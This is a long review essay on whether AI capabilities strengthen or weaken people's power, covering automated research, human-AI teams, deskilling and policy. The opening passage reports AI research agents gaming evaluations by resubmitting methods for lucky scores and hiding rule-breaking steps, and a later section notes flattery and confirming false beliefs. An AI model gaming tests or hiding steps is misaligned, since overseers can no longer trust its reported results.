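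A developer could use much the same process to make models more capable by replacing the tests of deception with tests of programming. Many programming tests have clear right answers, so this use may be easier to automate than much of safety research. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that existing tests could measure. They contrast these with problems such as supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to judge, where people might not notice an agent's mistakes. Even with clear tests, they caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by luck, and others hid steps that broke the rules.

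Starting the agents from a researcher's proposal did not improve their results, so they did not seem to need people's ideas, but people still had to choose the failures and the tests. This involves fewer people but gives them considerable power. When agents worked on only one test, their methods did not carry over to others, so a badly chosen set of tests could make a model look safer than it is.

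The research methods, like PHP's repairs, would remain useful if a company withdrew its agents. But companies with the most computing power can run the most agents and choose what goal they pursue. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is already speeding up work on AI capabilities. Safety research would have to gain at least as much from automation to keep up.

### Which capabilities lean one way

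The table shows what most affects whether each pair gives people more power or less.

| Pair | Who directs it | Who gets it first | Whether people can check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation and persuasion | The group, or a sponsor who wants a particular answer | Matters most before an election or a vote | Only if the operator reveals the rejected drafts or the sponsor |
| Synthesis and surveillance | An oversight body, or the institution that holds the data | Institutions have an advantage because they hold the data | Easier when the system cites a public record than when it flags a person |
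| Finding flaws | Developers, or attackers | Often decisive, because developers need time to repair a flaw | A working attack is easy to confirm, but a complete repair is not |
| Promises and threats | Everyone the commitment affects, or one side | Often decisive, because the side that commits first can make the other give way | Possible for a published contract, but hard for a secret pact |
| Research on safety and capability | Whoever chooses the goal and pays for computing power | Safety methods must be ready before the models that need them | Only where good tests exist |

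None of these five broad abilities helps people regardless of how it is used, though some narrower ones come closer. Software that repairs flaws and installs the repairs automatically mostly protects its owner, and a criminal gains little by having it too. But whoever controls the updates could use them to install something harmful.

Other narrow abilities tend to take power away from people. Identifying individuals in huge collections of data without their knowledge usually gives power to whoever holds the data. Fast, private persuasion on behalf of a hidden sponsor usually gives power to the sponsor, even when the cause is good. In both cases, though, much of the effect comes from secrecy, which is part of the use rather than the capability. A system with the same persuasive ability could openly argue both sides and help someone make up their mind. A list of good capabilities would therefore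 need to specify the application and conditions for each, which would make it more like a list of products and rules.

Researchers could test whether a system favours the same group whoever runs it by giving it to different owners. Suppose an AI mediator raises tenants' share of power by 6 points when tenants run it but lowers it by 4 when landlords do. Automatic repairs raise tenants' share by 3 points when tenants run them and by 1 when landlords do, so only the repairs favour tenants under both owners. If landlords run each system in 80% of cases, the mediator lowers tenants' share by an average of 2 points (0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 4), and the repairs raise it by 1.4. A funder who can't influence ownership should support the repairs, but one who can put the mediator under tenants' control might do more good with that.

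No study has yet done this for any of the five pairs. Hackenburg and colleagues come fairly close because they randomly assigned people to AI or human persuaders, but they measured how far opinions moved, not whether people gained power. A better test would give both sides AI persuaders, then check whether people's choices matched what they would have wanted after a week of careful study. For software flaws, researchers could track several hundred that AI had found, recording whether defenders or attackers found each one first and how many servers attackers entered before the owners patched them. They would need to repeat the count with each new generation of models, because PHP's 67-day lead could disappear if attackers learned to use the same tools as well as Calif did.

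## Do people still add something, and do they keep their skills?

PHP's developers gained from AI's ability to find flaws partly because people still had to fix them. An AI capability complements people's work only while they contribute something the AI can't, and to keep contributing they need to keep their skills. Hundreds of experiments have measured what people add to AI's work, but far fewer have measured how working with AI affects their skills, and most of those were short.

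### When a team beats both of its members

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, human-AI teams performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

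Whether the person helped depended mainly on who was better to begin with. When people were better than AI, teams beat them by 0.46 standard deviations. When AI was better, teams did 0.54 worse than AI alone. One study in the collection found both patterns, using AI systems of equal accuracy:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
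| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, so someone who couldn't tell good advice from bad could easily make the result worse.

Teams also did better at creating things, such as text and images, than at choosing between options. They did 0.27 standard deviations worse than their better member on decisions and 0.19 better on creative work, though that gain could have been chance. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision. In creative work, a person can supply the idea while AI fills in the routine parts. This is closer to the ten-step product, where AI's nine steps were worthless without the worker's tenth.

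Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone) repeated the exercise in October 2026 with 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. Teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also tested AI alone, teams fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever of the two did better alone. That shortfall is bigger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so the change may not be real.

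Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This is a correlation, and researchers may have divided the work in tasks that suited division anyway. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the models in it are probably well behind those of late 2026.

### What it takes to improve on AI's answer

A person who reviews AI's answers helps by correcting the wrong ones and does harm by rejecting the right ones. Suppose AI is right with probability *a*. When it is wrong, the person still reaches the right answer with probability *c*, and when it is right, the person spoils the answer with probability *s*. Together they are right with probability

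*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

A person who reviews an AI's answers raises accuracy above the AI's own rate, *a*, only if *c*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *c* is the person's chance of fixing a wrong answer and *s* is their chance of spoiling a right one. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the person must be more than three times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. At 90%, they must be more than nine times as likely, and at 99%, more than 99 times. If *c* and *s* stay the same as the AI improves, a reviewer who once raised accuracy can start to lower it.

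*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides numbers for this formula. In the study, 46 doctors in dermatology answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw an answer with sources from an AI system called CORA and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

But the paper's counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. The doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases CORA got wrong, and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 it got right. They were therefore about three times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. To do better than CORA alone, they needed to be more than seven times as likely, because CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong.

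CORA's sources were meant to help doctors check its answers, but they sometimes led doctors to accept wrong ones. When a doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where none of the sources seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small, and the doctors themselves judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer.

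Training doesn't reliably stop doctors from being misled by wrong AI advice. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in which 44 doctors took a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers. They then diagnosed six cases and could consult AI advice on each. Doctors whose advice was accurate scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. Because every doctor took the course, the trial can't show whether it helped.

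Better AI may also make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which recruiters with high-quality AI read CVs less carefully and did worse than recruiters with deliberately imperfect AI. If this is common, people catch fewer errors as AI improves, which is when the formula requires them to be more discerning.

### Doctors with AI and AI without doctors

Medicine has some of the best experiments on this question. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to their performance, although GPT-4 alone did much better than the doctors.

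*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a better way for doctors and AI to work together would help. The study's version of GPT-4 gave its own assessment, compared it with the doctor's, and pointed out where the two differed. Some of the 70 doctors saw the AI's assessment first, and others gave their own first.

| Study | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
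|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI's opinion first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor's opinion first | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The new design clearly helped the doctors, and the remaining gap between them and AI alone could be chance. (The paper's summary gives AI alone 90% instead of 87%.) But nothing in the table suggests that the doctors outperformed AI alone. In a separate trial by Goh's group, 92 doctors decided how to treat patients. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes to each case. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that these doctors didn't reliably beat GPT-4 alone either.

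AI has improved a great deal since GPT-4. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO, a system that imitates a panel of doctors discussing a case. Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe the test in *SDBench*. The system first gets a short summary that doesn't give away the diagnosis. It then asks questions and orders medical tests, and a "gatekeeper" supplies the results from the case record, or makes up realistic ones if the record has none. The system can commit to a diagnosis at any point.

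Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, was right in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors were right in 36% when they could use textbooks and online references, and in 22% when they couldn't. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%. The doctors were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would send many of the hardest cases to specialists.

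Microsoft's reported results don't include doctors working with MAI-DxO. To improve on a system that is right 83% of the time, a doctor would have to be about five times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one to a wrong one. That would be difficult for someone who solves about a third of the cases alone. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital, but it will compare the system's assessments with doctors' independent ones, so it may not show how well they could do together.

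A better diagnosis doesn't always make a patient healthier. A trial in Kenya gave some clinicians an AI tool that read their notes during a visit and warned them about possible mistakes. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the quality of decisions improved but short-term patient outcomes did not change significantly. According to the medical reference service epocrates, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. Because failures were so rare, a trial of 9,691 patients could easily have missed a one-quarter reduction in them.

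The best evidence that people still add something comes from combining many opinions. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI systems did better than groups of only people or only AI systems, because people and AI make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, compared with 80% if they all make the same mistakes.

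To benefit from this, the person and the AI each have to form an opinion before seeing the other's. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's view, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't always do so. Doctors also lose the final say in a group like this. A doctor's opinion improves the group's result, but it counts as only one vote.

### How the advantage ended in chess

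Chess shows how long the advantage of a human-computer team might last. In 1998, a year after losing to the computer Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult computers. In 2005, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov argued in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that a good way of working with computers had mattered more than chess skill or computing power.

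As chess programs kept improving, their human partners found it harder to tell when the programs were wrong. By the late 2010s, people added little to the best programs. Elite correspondence players, who are allowed to use them, now draw nearly all their games. Human-AI teams could therefore beat a computer playing alone for perhaps 15 or 20 years.

The period in which people still add something to an AI's work could be shorter in other fields than it was in chess, because AI is now improving faster than chess programs did. It could also be longer, because chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, while a tenant negotiating over her leaking roof knows things her AI representative doesn't, including how much she wants to stay.

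Chess also shows that people can remain skilled at something AI does better. Players study with computers but can't use them in ordinary tournaments, so they have a strong reason to remember what they learn. An insurance company has no similar reason to make its staff assess claims without AI.

### Judgement that AI still lacks

People still seem better than models at judging which research is worth doing. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a test in which models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

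The models may be even weaker than they appear, because some of the 60% could be luck. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would reach 60% about 4% of the time. If ten models guessed, at least one would reach 60% about a third of the time. But the test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research will succeed, so a model that disagreed with them for good reasons would also score badly.

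Chen and colleagues found that AI agents can already develop better training methods than researchers do when somebody has defined success. If people are still better at choosing the goal, they complement those agents. But models improved from under 1% to 100% on one reasoning test during 2026, so a low score now is weak evidence that models will still score low next year.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. This suggests that programmers there still complement AI, but it is weaker evidence of how many programmers Google needs. If the time a person spent on each change fell from five hours to five minutes, the figure could stay at 88% while the human work required fell by a factor of 60.

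### Losing a skill and never learning it

People who could still add something may lose the ability through lack of practice. The best-known evidence comes from endoscopists, doctors who look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight possible growths. After the centres introduced AI, the date of each examination determined whether the doctor used it.

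The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that may become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. This drop is what we would expect if the same doctors had become worse at searching by themselves.

The study was observational, so changes in the patients or workload may also have contributed to the drop. The doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI, which is below the earlier rate without it. Trials have generally found that AI raises detection, so either the doctors had lost enough skill to cancel that benefit or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Three months is too short to tell whether the doctors would recover their skill with practice.

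Students who rely on AI may never learn the skill. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics in class, then took an exam without any help. During practice, some students used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some used a GPT-4 tutor, and a control group had only books and notes. Teachers had given the tutor the correct solutions and told it to offer hints without revealing the answer.

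| | Practice score, compared with control | Exam score, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Students with the ordinary chatbot often asked for the answer. They did worse in the exam but didn't think they had learned less, so they had no reason to change how they used it. The tutor didn't cause this harm, but the large advantage students had while practising with it didn't carry over to the exam. The study covered four sessions. Over a whole school year, the losses might grow, or students might learn better habits.

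Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Half could ask an AI assistant for help with two tasks. In a quiz shortly afterwards, the AI group scored 50% on average and the others scored 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been chance. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need when they check AI's work.

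Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Programmers who let it write everything, or had it fix each error for them, mostly scored below 40%. Those who asked about concepts, or asked for explanations along with the code, scored 65% or more. But people chose their own approach, so those who asked more questions may have been keener to learn.

AI can also teach people more than a class does. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin and colleagues (2025) tested an AI tutor with 194 physics students at Harvard. The students learned about twice as much with the tutor as in a well-taught class, and usually in less time. The tutor gave them one step at a time and told them to think before asking for help. The researchers tested them straight after each lesson, so the trial doesn't show how much they remembered later.

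The Kenyan clinics may offer a way for people to keep their skills while using AI. Clinicians there made their own decisions, and the tool interrupted only when it detected a problem. In an earlier study at the same clinics, covering 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors. They also triggered fewer serious warnings over time, which suggests that they were learning from it. But they might only have learned to write notes that didn't trigger warnings. To test this, researchers would need to switch the tool off and see whether the clinicians still made fewer errors.

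The designs that best protected skills all required people to do some of the thinking before AI gave an answer. This usually takes longer, so a hospital or software company that pays by the hour has a reason to prefer designs that teach workers less, particularly if it expects to need fewer workers later.

### Handing over personal decisions

People can also lose the habit of making judgements about their own lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used AI to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for three ways a conversation might disempower someone. The AI might confirm a false belief, make a moral judgement for the person, or write something the person then uses word for word, such as a message to a partner.

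Severe cases were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 had the potential to seriously distort the person's view of reality, one in 2,100 to distort their value judgements, and one in 6,000 to lead them to act in ways that didn't reflect their own values. At the first rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 such conversations. Milder cases were much more common.

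The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm because they could rarely see what people did afterwards. The conversations also came from one company's users. Perhaps most worryingly, people gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. Companies that train models to earn good ratings may unintentionally make the problem worse.

Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, suggests letting AI mislead people in a safe setting so they learn to resist it. In his courses, students encounter convincing mistakes and flattery, then practise deciding whether to accept an answer, check it or ask an expert. He compares this to a vaccine. Similar methods have helped people recognise misinformation, but nobody has tested this one against ordinary teaching. Planted errors still seemed to mislead some doctors after the 20-hour course, which is a reason for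 caution.

### Two rules for keeping people involved

Utah is testing a rule that reduces human involvement as an AI system builds a track record. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot that lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a visit to a doctor, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

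The first stage can catch frequent mistakes but not rare ones. If the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 200, there is a 61% chance that it makes none with the first 100 patients, so even a perfect reviewer would probably see nothing wrong. That chance falls to 8% after 500 patients. The second stage is therefore more informative, but by then the AI's decisions have already taken effect.

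For acne creams this seems a reasonable balance. If states extend the same approach to harder decisions, the weekly sample and the skill of the people who check it will matter more. A physician who no longer prescribes may become worse at spotting a bad prescription. Planting errors in the sample, as with the insurance claims, would show whether this was happening.

For 2027, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lets authors use AI as much as they like but requires a video of an author explaining each paper. The organisers argue in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. They also limit each author to five submissions and publish the submissions with the authors' names. Even so, the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, about twice as many as in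 each of the previous two years.

Utah's rule keeps a person involved to catch AI's mistakes, so that person becomes less necessary as the AI improves. STOC's rule is meant to make sure that somebody understands the work, so it would still apply if AI never made a mistake. This protects skill more directly, but a recorded video is weak evidence of understanding, because an author could rehearse an AI-written script and nobody can interrupt a recording with a question. A group of theory faculty wants hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's recent works and test how well the candidate understands them, according to Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026). A live discussion would be harder to fake, though it would take far more of the committee's time.

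### A study that could settle the matter

No existing study follows the same people long enough to show whether they keep their skills. Vaccaro and colleagues say their 2026 analysis can't answer this question. In *Combodied Agents*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of AI should measure what people can still understand and do after using it, as well as whether the AI completed the task.

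A three-year trial in endoscopy would be a good place to start. Researchers would randomly assign 100 volunteer endoscopists to work without AI, 100 to use it for every patient, and 100 to use it on all but one day a week. Every six months, all 300 would examine the same recorded procedures without AI, and the researchers would run the AI alone on those recordings. The results would show whether the doctors were losing skill, whether one day of practice a week prevented it, and whether doctors could still find anything the AI missed.

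To detect a fall in the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 28% to 25%, the trial would need about 3,400 patients examined without AI in each group, even if each patient's result were independent of the others. Patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results, so the real number might be three times higher, at about 100 patients for each doctor. The Polish study had 1,443 patients examined without AI and 19 doctors. Patients might also object to an examination without AI if it made a missed cancer more likely, and researchers would then have to rely more on the recordings.

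Trainees would need a separate trial, because someone who has always worked with AI has no earlier skill to lose. The researchers should also record how often doctors overrule the AI and whether hospitals let them, because a doctor who can still find a growth that the AI missed has lost power if they no longer have the authority to remove it.

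## Can developers, funders and governments change what arrives first?

A hospital can schedule a day of practice without AI, but it can only choose from the diagnostic systems that companies sell. To change what those companies build first, somebody has to make a particular kind of AI easier to build or more profitable to sell. There are several ways to do this, though Barnett and his co-authors doubt that such efforts can change much.

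### Bringing one application forward

Forethought recommends finding out what is holding an application back, which is often a lack of data. For example, a company building an assistant to stop officials from making serious mistakes may have thousands of finished reports to train it on but few records of the mistakes. A funder could pay to have such records collected. For automated research, it would help to save the working notes and conversations that researchers rarely publish.

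Good evaluations speed up development. If a computer can score a task, a model can practise it millions of times, as AlphaGo did by playing Go against itself. A public score also gives developers something to compete on. Somebody who wants better AI mediators might therefore achieve more by building a good test of mediation than by building a mediator. Forethought thinks that even when data is the main obstacle, a prize for better benchmarks might help more than collecting the data directly.

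Scaffolding is software built around a model to make it better at a particular job. A scaffold for mediating between tenants could have the model interview each one separately and draft a proposal, then have a second copy of the model look for objections. The next model may not need this help, but the scaffold could still be worth building if it works during a critical period or produces data for later systems.

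Computing power will matter more as AI does more of the research. Suppose a company uses 2% of its research computing to develop tools that check whether AI's claims are true. Raising this to 6% would let it run three times as many experiments on those tools without hiring anyone. A few executives can make that decision, so Forethought wants people to win their support early. OpenAI's funding of the PHP audit was a small step of this kind. A Google team later found the same flaws independently, so defenders would probably have found them without OpenAI's money, but later.

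Sometimes the technology is ready but people don't use it because it is awkward or they don't trust it. A better interface can help, and it can also change how much people delegate. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared ordinary chat and its Cowork product with Claude Code, an agent used mainly for programming. It rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much Claude decided for itself. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, and about two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more on the same tasks. When people wrote a blog post or article, the median conversation had 13 rounds in chat or Cowork and a single human prompt in Claude Code.

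The gap was still 0.26 points among sessions that used the same class of model, Sonnet. This suggests that a company can make the same model more of a complement or more of a substitute by changing the product around it. But people may choose Claude Code because they want to hand over a whole job. To measure the effect of the interface itself, Anthropic would have to randomly assign people to the two products.

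### Public purchasing and taxes

A government can be the first customer for a tool that investors won't fund. Suppose a city has 5,000 housing disputes a year and promises to pay $200 for each one that an approved AI mediator settles. Developers then know, before they write any code, that the market is worth up to $1 million a year. The city can also set conditions, such as letting tenants see the drafts the mediator rejected and keeping a human mediator available.

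Acemoglu and his co-authors propose public spending, among other measures, and health care and education seem good places to start because governments already pay for much of both. Government purchasing also partly answers AEI's objection that the effects of technology depend on millions of business decisions, since a single buyer can specify what it wants. It works less well for tools that check on government agencies, and a legislature or an independent auditor would have to buy those.

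Taxes can favour machines when a firm pays tax on wages but little or none on the software that replaces workers. Suppose a worker costs a firm $50,000 in pay and $10,000 in tax, while an AI system that does the same job costs $55,000 and has no similar tax. The firm saves $5,000 by replacing the worker, even though the AI costs more before tax. If the AI were also taxed at 20%, it would cost $66,000 and the firm would keep the worker.

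With equal taxes, the firm would wait until the AI's price fell below $50,000 instead of $60,000. This would delay automation by about three and a half years if the price fell by 5% a year, but by only about six months if it fell by 30% a year. Equal taxes therefore remove a bias but give workers little extra time if AI gets cheaper quickly. They would also raise the price of AI that assists workers, unless the government could distinguish it from AI that replaces them, and Gans doubts that anybody can do this reliably.

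### Scoring people and AI together

Most benchmarks test AI alone, so developers who compete on them get better at replacing people. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, proposed "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, a description of their project, gives the team's performance as

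*Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*)

Here *K* is the computing budget and *L* is the minutes of human time. Researchers would report the score for people alone, *f*(0, *L*), for AI alone, *f*(*K*, 0), and for the two together. They would also estimate how much the score rises with each extra minute of human work.

All of these numbers matter, because ranking models by only one of them could reward the wrong thing. Suppose model A solves 70% of tasks alone and 80% with a person, while model B solves 92% alone and 93% with a person. Ranking by the team's score would put B first, though the person adds only one point. Ranking by what the person adds would put A first, but a developer could then improve its model's rank by making it worse at working alone. It would be fairer to compare models that do equally well alone and see which gains more from a person's help.

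In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind for programming. Forty-five students and recent graduates each did two tasks alone and two with an AI assistant.

| Who did the tasks | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.67% |
| AI, with human help only for technical failures | 2.89% |
| People alone | 18.89% |
| People and AI together | 31.11% |

The teams clearly beat both people and AI working alone, but the researchers had chosen tasks that AI rarely solved alone. They accepted a type of task only if their main model solved at most 5% of the examples and each of the other models they checked solved at most 10%. The models date from July 2025, and Luo and colleagues expect later ones to solve some of the tasks without help, so a test like this needs new tasks whenever models improve. The main idea also didn't always come from the participants, about half of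 whom said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI suggested.

AI can still save people time after it has mastered a benchmark. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), people tried to reproduce the results of 20 research papers by running the original code. Working with an AI agent more than halved the time they took. The real saving was probably larger, because a fifth of the sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit unfinished. But the best agent had scored 100% on the study's benchmark of similar tasks without human help, and the experiment doesn't show whether people improved on what the AI could do alone.

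### Why team evaluations cost more

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* attributes the cost to recruiting skilled people, agreeing on how they will work with the AI, and running the AI alone on matching tasks. A small benefit from human involvement is also expensive to detect. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, give a formula for the number of tasks that is enough to show that a team beats both people alone and AI alone. With a 5% risk of a false positive and at least an 80% chance of detecting a real lead, it is roughly

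*n* = 8.6 × *σ*²/*Δ*²

where *Δ* is the team's average lead and *σ* is how much that lead varies from task to task. The test needs enough tasks for the harder of the two comparisons. Suppose *σ* is 50 points, and a team beats people alone by 20 points and AI alone by 5. About 54 tasks would be enough for the first comparison, but the second needs 860. If each task takes an hour of an engineer's time at $100, the team's work costs $86,000. Running AI alone on the same tasks at $2 each would cost $1,720.

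To save money, Khosravi and Huo would repeat only some tasks without AI or without the person. Their method favours tasks whose results are hard to predict and cheap to obtain. If two tasks are equally unpredictable but one costs four times as much to repeat, the more expensive task is half as likely to be selected. The method then gives more weight to results from tasks that were less likely to be selected, so the average isn't skewed towards the tasks it favours. It can do worse than a simpler method when the two comparisons are about equally hard.

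They also reanalysed six sets of medical results, and in all six, doctors with AI did better than doctors alone but worse than AI alone. A company that paid for such a test might therefore learn that it should remove the person, so evaluations of people working with AI could speed up replacement as well as slow it down.

Competitions are cheaper because people volunteer. *AgentDS*, a data science contest in October 2025, let teams use any AI tools, and the organisers later added AI systems working alone to the ranking. More than 400 people registered, but according to the *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) only 80 took part in successful submissions. People who finish a contest are probably keener and more skilled than ordinary workers, so their results may overstate what most people would add.

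In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) suggest that developers test a model first alone, then with AI systems that imitate people, and finally, if the model is close to release, with real people. Simulating people is cheap, but simulated people probably show less bias and tiredness than real users and vary less. A developer who relied on them might build an assistant that works better with simulated people than with real ones.

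Kulveit and colleagues propose a first experiment in which people would fix real software problems alone, together with AI, or by passing work back and forth with it. The experiment would also test AI alone. Every participant would take an unaided test before and after, adding a measure of skill that most human-AI experiments lack.

It is getting harder to test how people perform without AI. *Cyborg evals*, a 2026 forum post, quotes a METR survey in which 30–50% of developers said they held back some tasks from its study because they didn't want to do them without AI. The post proposes comparing people who use the current model with people who use the next one, which would be cheaper and closer to how people now work. This would show how much more the new model helps, but researchers would still need to test the model alone to see whether people contribute anything.

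### What people delegate and what they want to delegate

Anthropic calls a conversation automated if the user gives Claude a task with little or no further input. This includes giving a single instruction, such as to translate a document, and sending corrections until the result is right. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) counts three other patterns as augmentation: developing work with Claude, asking it to check something, and learning from it.

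By this measure, people using Claude's website and app collaborate with it slightly more than they used to. Augmentation rose from 47% of conversations in 2025 to 52%, according to Kulveit and his co-authors, and reached 53% in February 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software delegated much more, and Anthropic classified 77% of their use as automated in September 2025. That share fell sharply by February 2026, but the fall may be misleading. PPC Land attributes it to how Anthropic classifies requests from Claude Code, which accounts for much of this traffic and splits one job into many small requests. The June report doesn't give a new overall split.

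Conversation counts also don't show how much work each conversation involves. If 53 out of 100 conversations are collaborative but each delegated one does ten times as much work, collaboration accounts for only about 10% of the work. By August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Staff have started building tools to monitor the agents, which suggests that better ways to supervise AI would find customers without grant funding.

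Funders could look for neglected tools by comparing what investors back with what workers want. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,500 American workers about their own tasks. Workers favoured automating 46% of the tasks, and in 47 of 104 occupations the most common preference was an equal partnership with AI. The researchers also matched start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks the start-ups worked on, and 41% of the matches were to tasks that workers had little wish to automate.

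But automating what workers dislike may not protect their power. A clerk might give up a dull monthly reconciliation that only she knows how to do, and in doing so lose her best reason for a pay rise. And if everyone in an office hands over the tedious 40% of their work, the employer may decide it needs fewer people.

Later research suggests that many people want both collaboration and automation. About 9,700 Claude users answered the survey in Anthropic's June report. Over half hoped for meaningful work alongside AI, and just over half hoped it would take over tedious tasks. The users who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. The respondents aren't typical workers, since about 30% had computing or mathematical jobs and only 12% were women. More than a third thought a junior colleague had over a 60% chance of losing their job within a year.

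Surveys of workers also miss people who were never hired. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found few layoffs but less hiring. Existing staff could truthfully say that AI helps them while the next generation never gets the chance to learn the work. A government that wanted to prevent this would need to support training as well as better tools for people who already have jobs.

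### Two attempts to steer

In 2025, the Future of Life Foundation, a nonprofit that helps start new organisations, ran a twelve-week fellowship on AI for human reasoning. Fellows built prototypes of tools to help people judge evidence and make decisions together. Prototypes can show investors what is possible, but they are weak evidence that the fellowship changed what arrived first. Showing that would require evidence that people kept using the tools and that nobody else would have built them soon afterwards.

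Anthropic took a different approach with the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026 and uses in training. Under this constitution, Claude is meant to support people's independent thinking and discourage dependence they wouldn't endorse on reflection. For example, somebody who wants to learn programming needs a different answer from somebody who only wants a working program. Claude is also meant to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Anthropic shares the worry about AI-enabled coups that Davidson and his co-authors describe.

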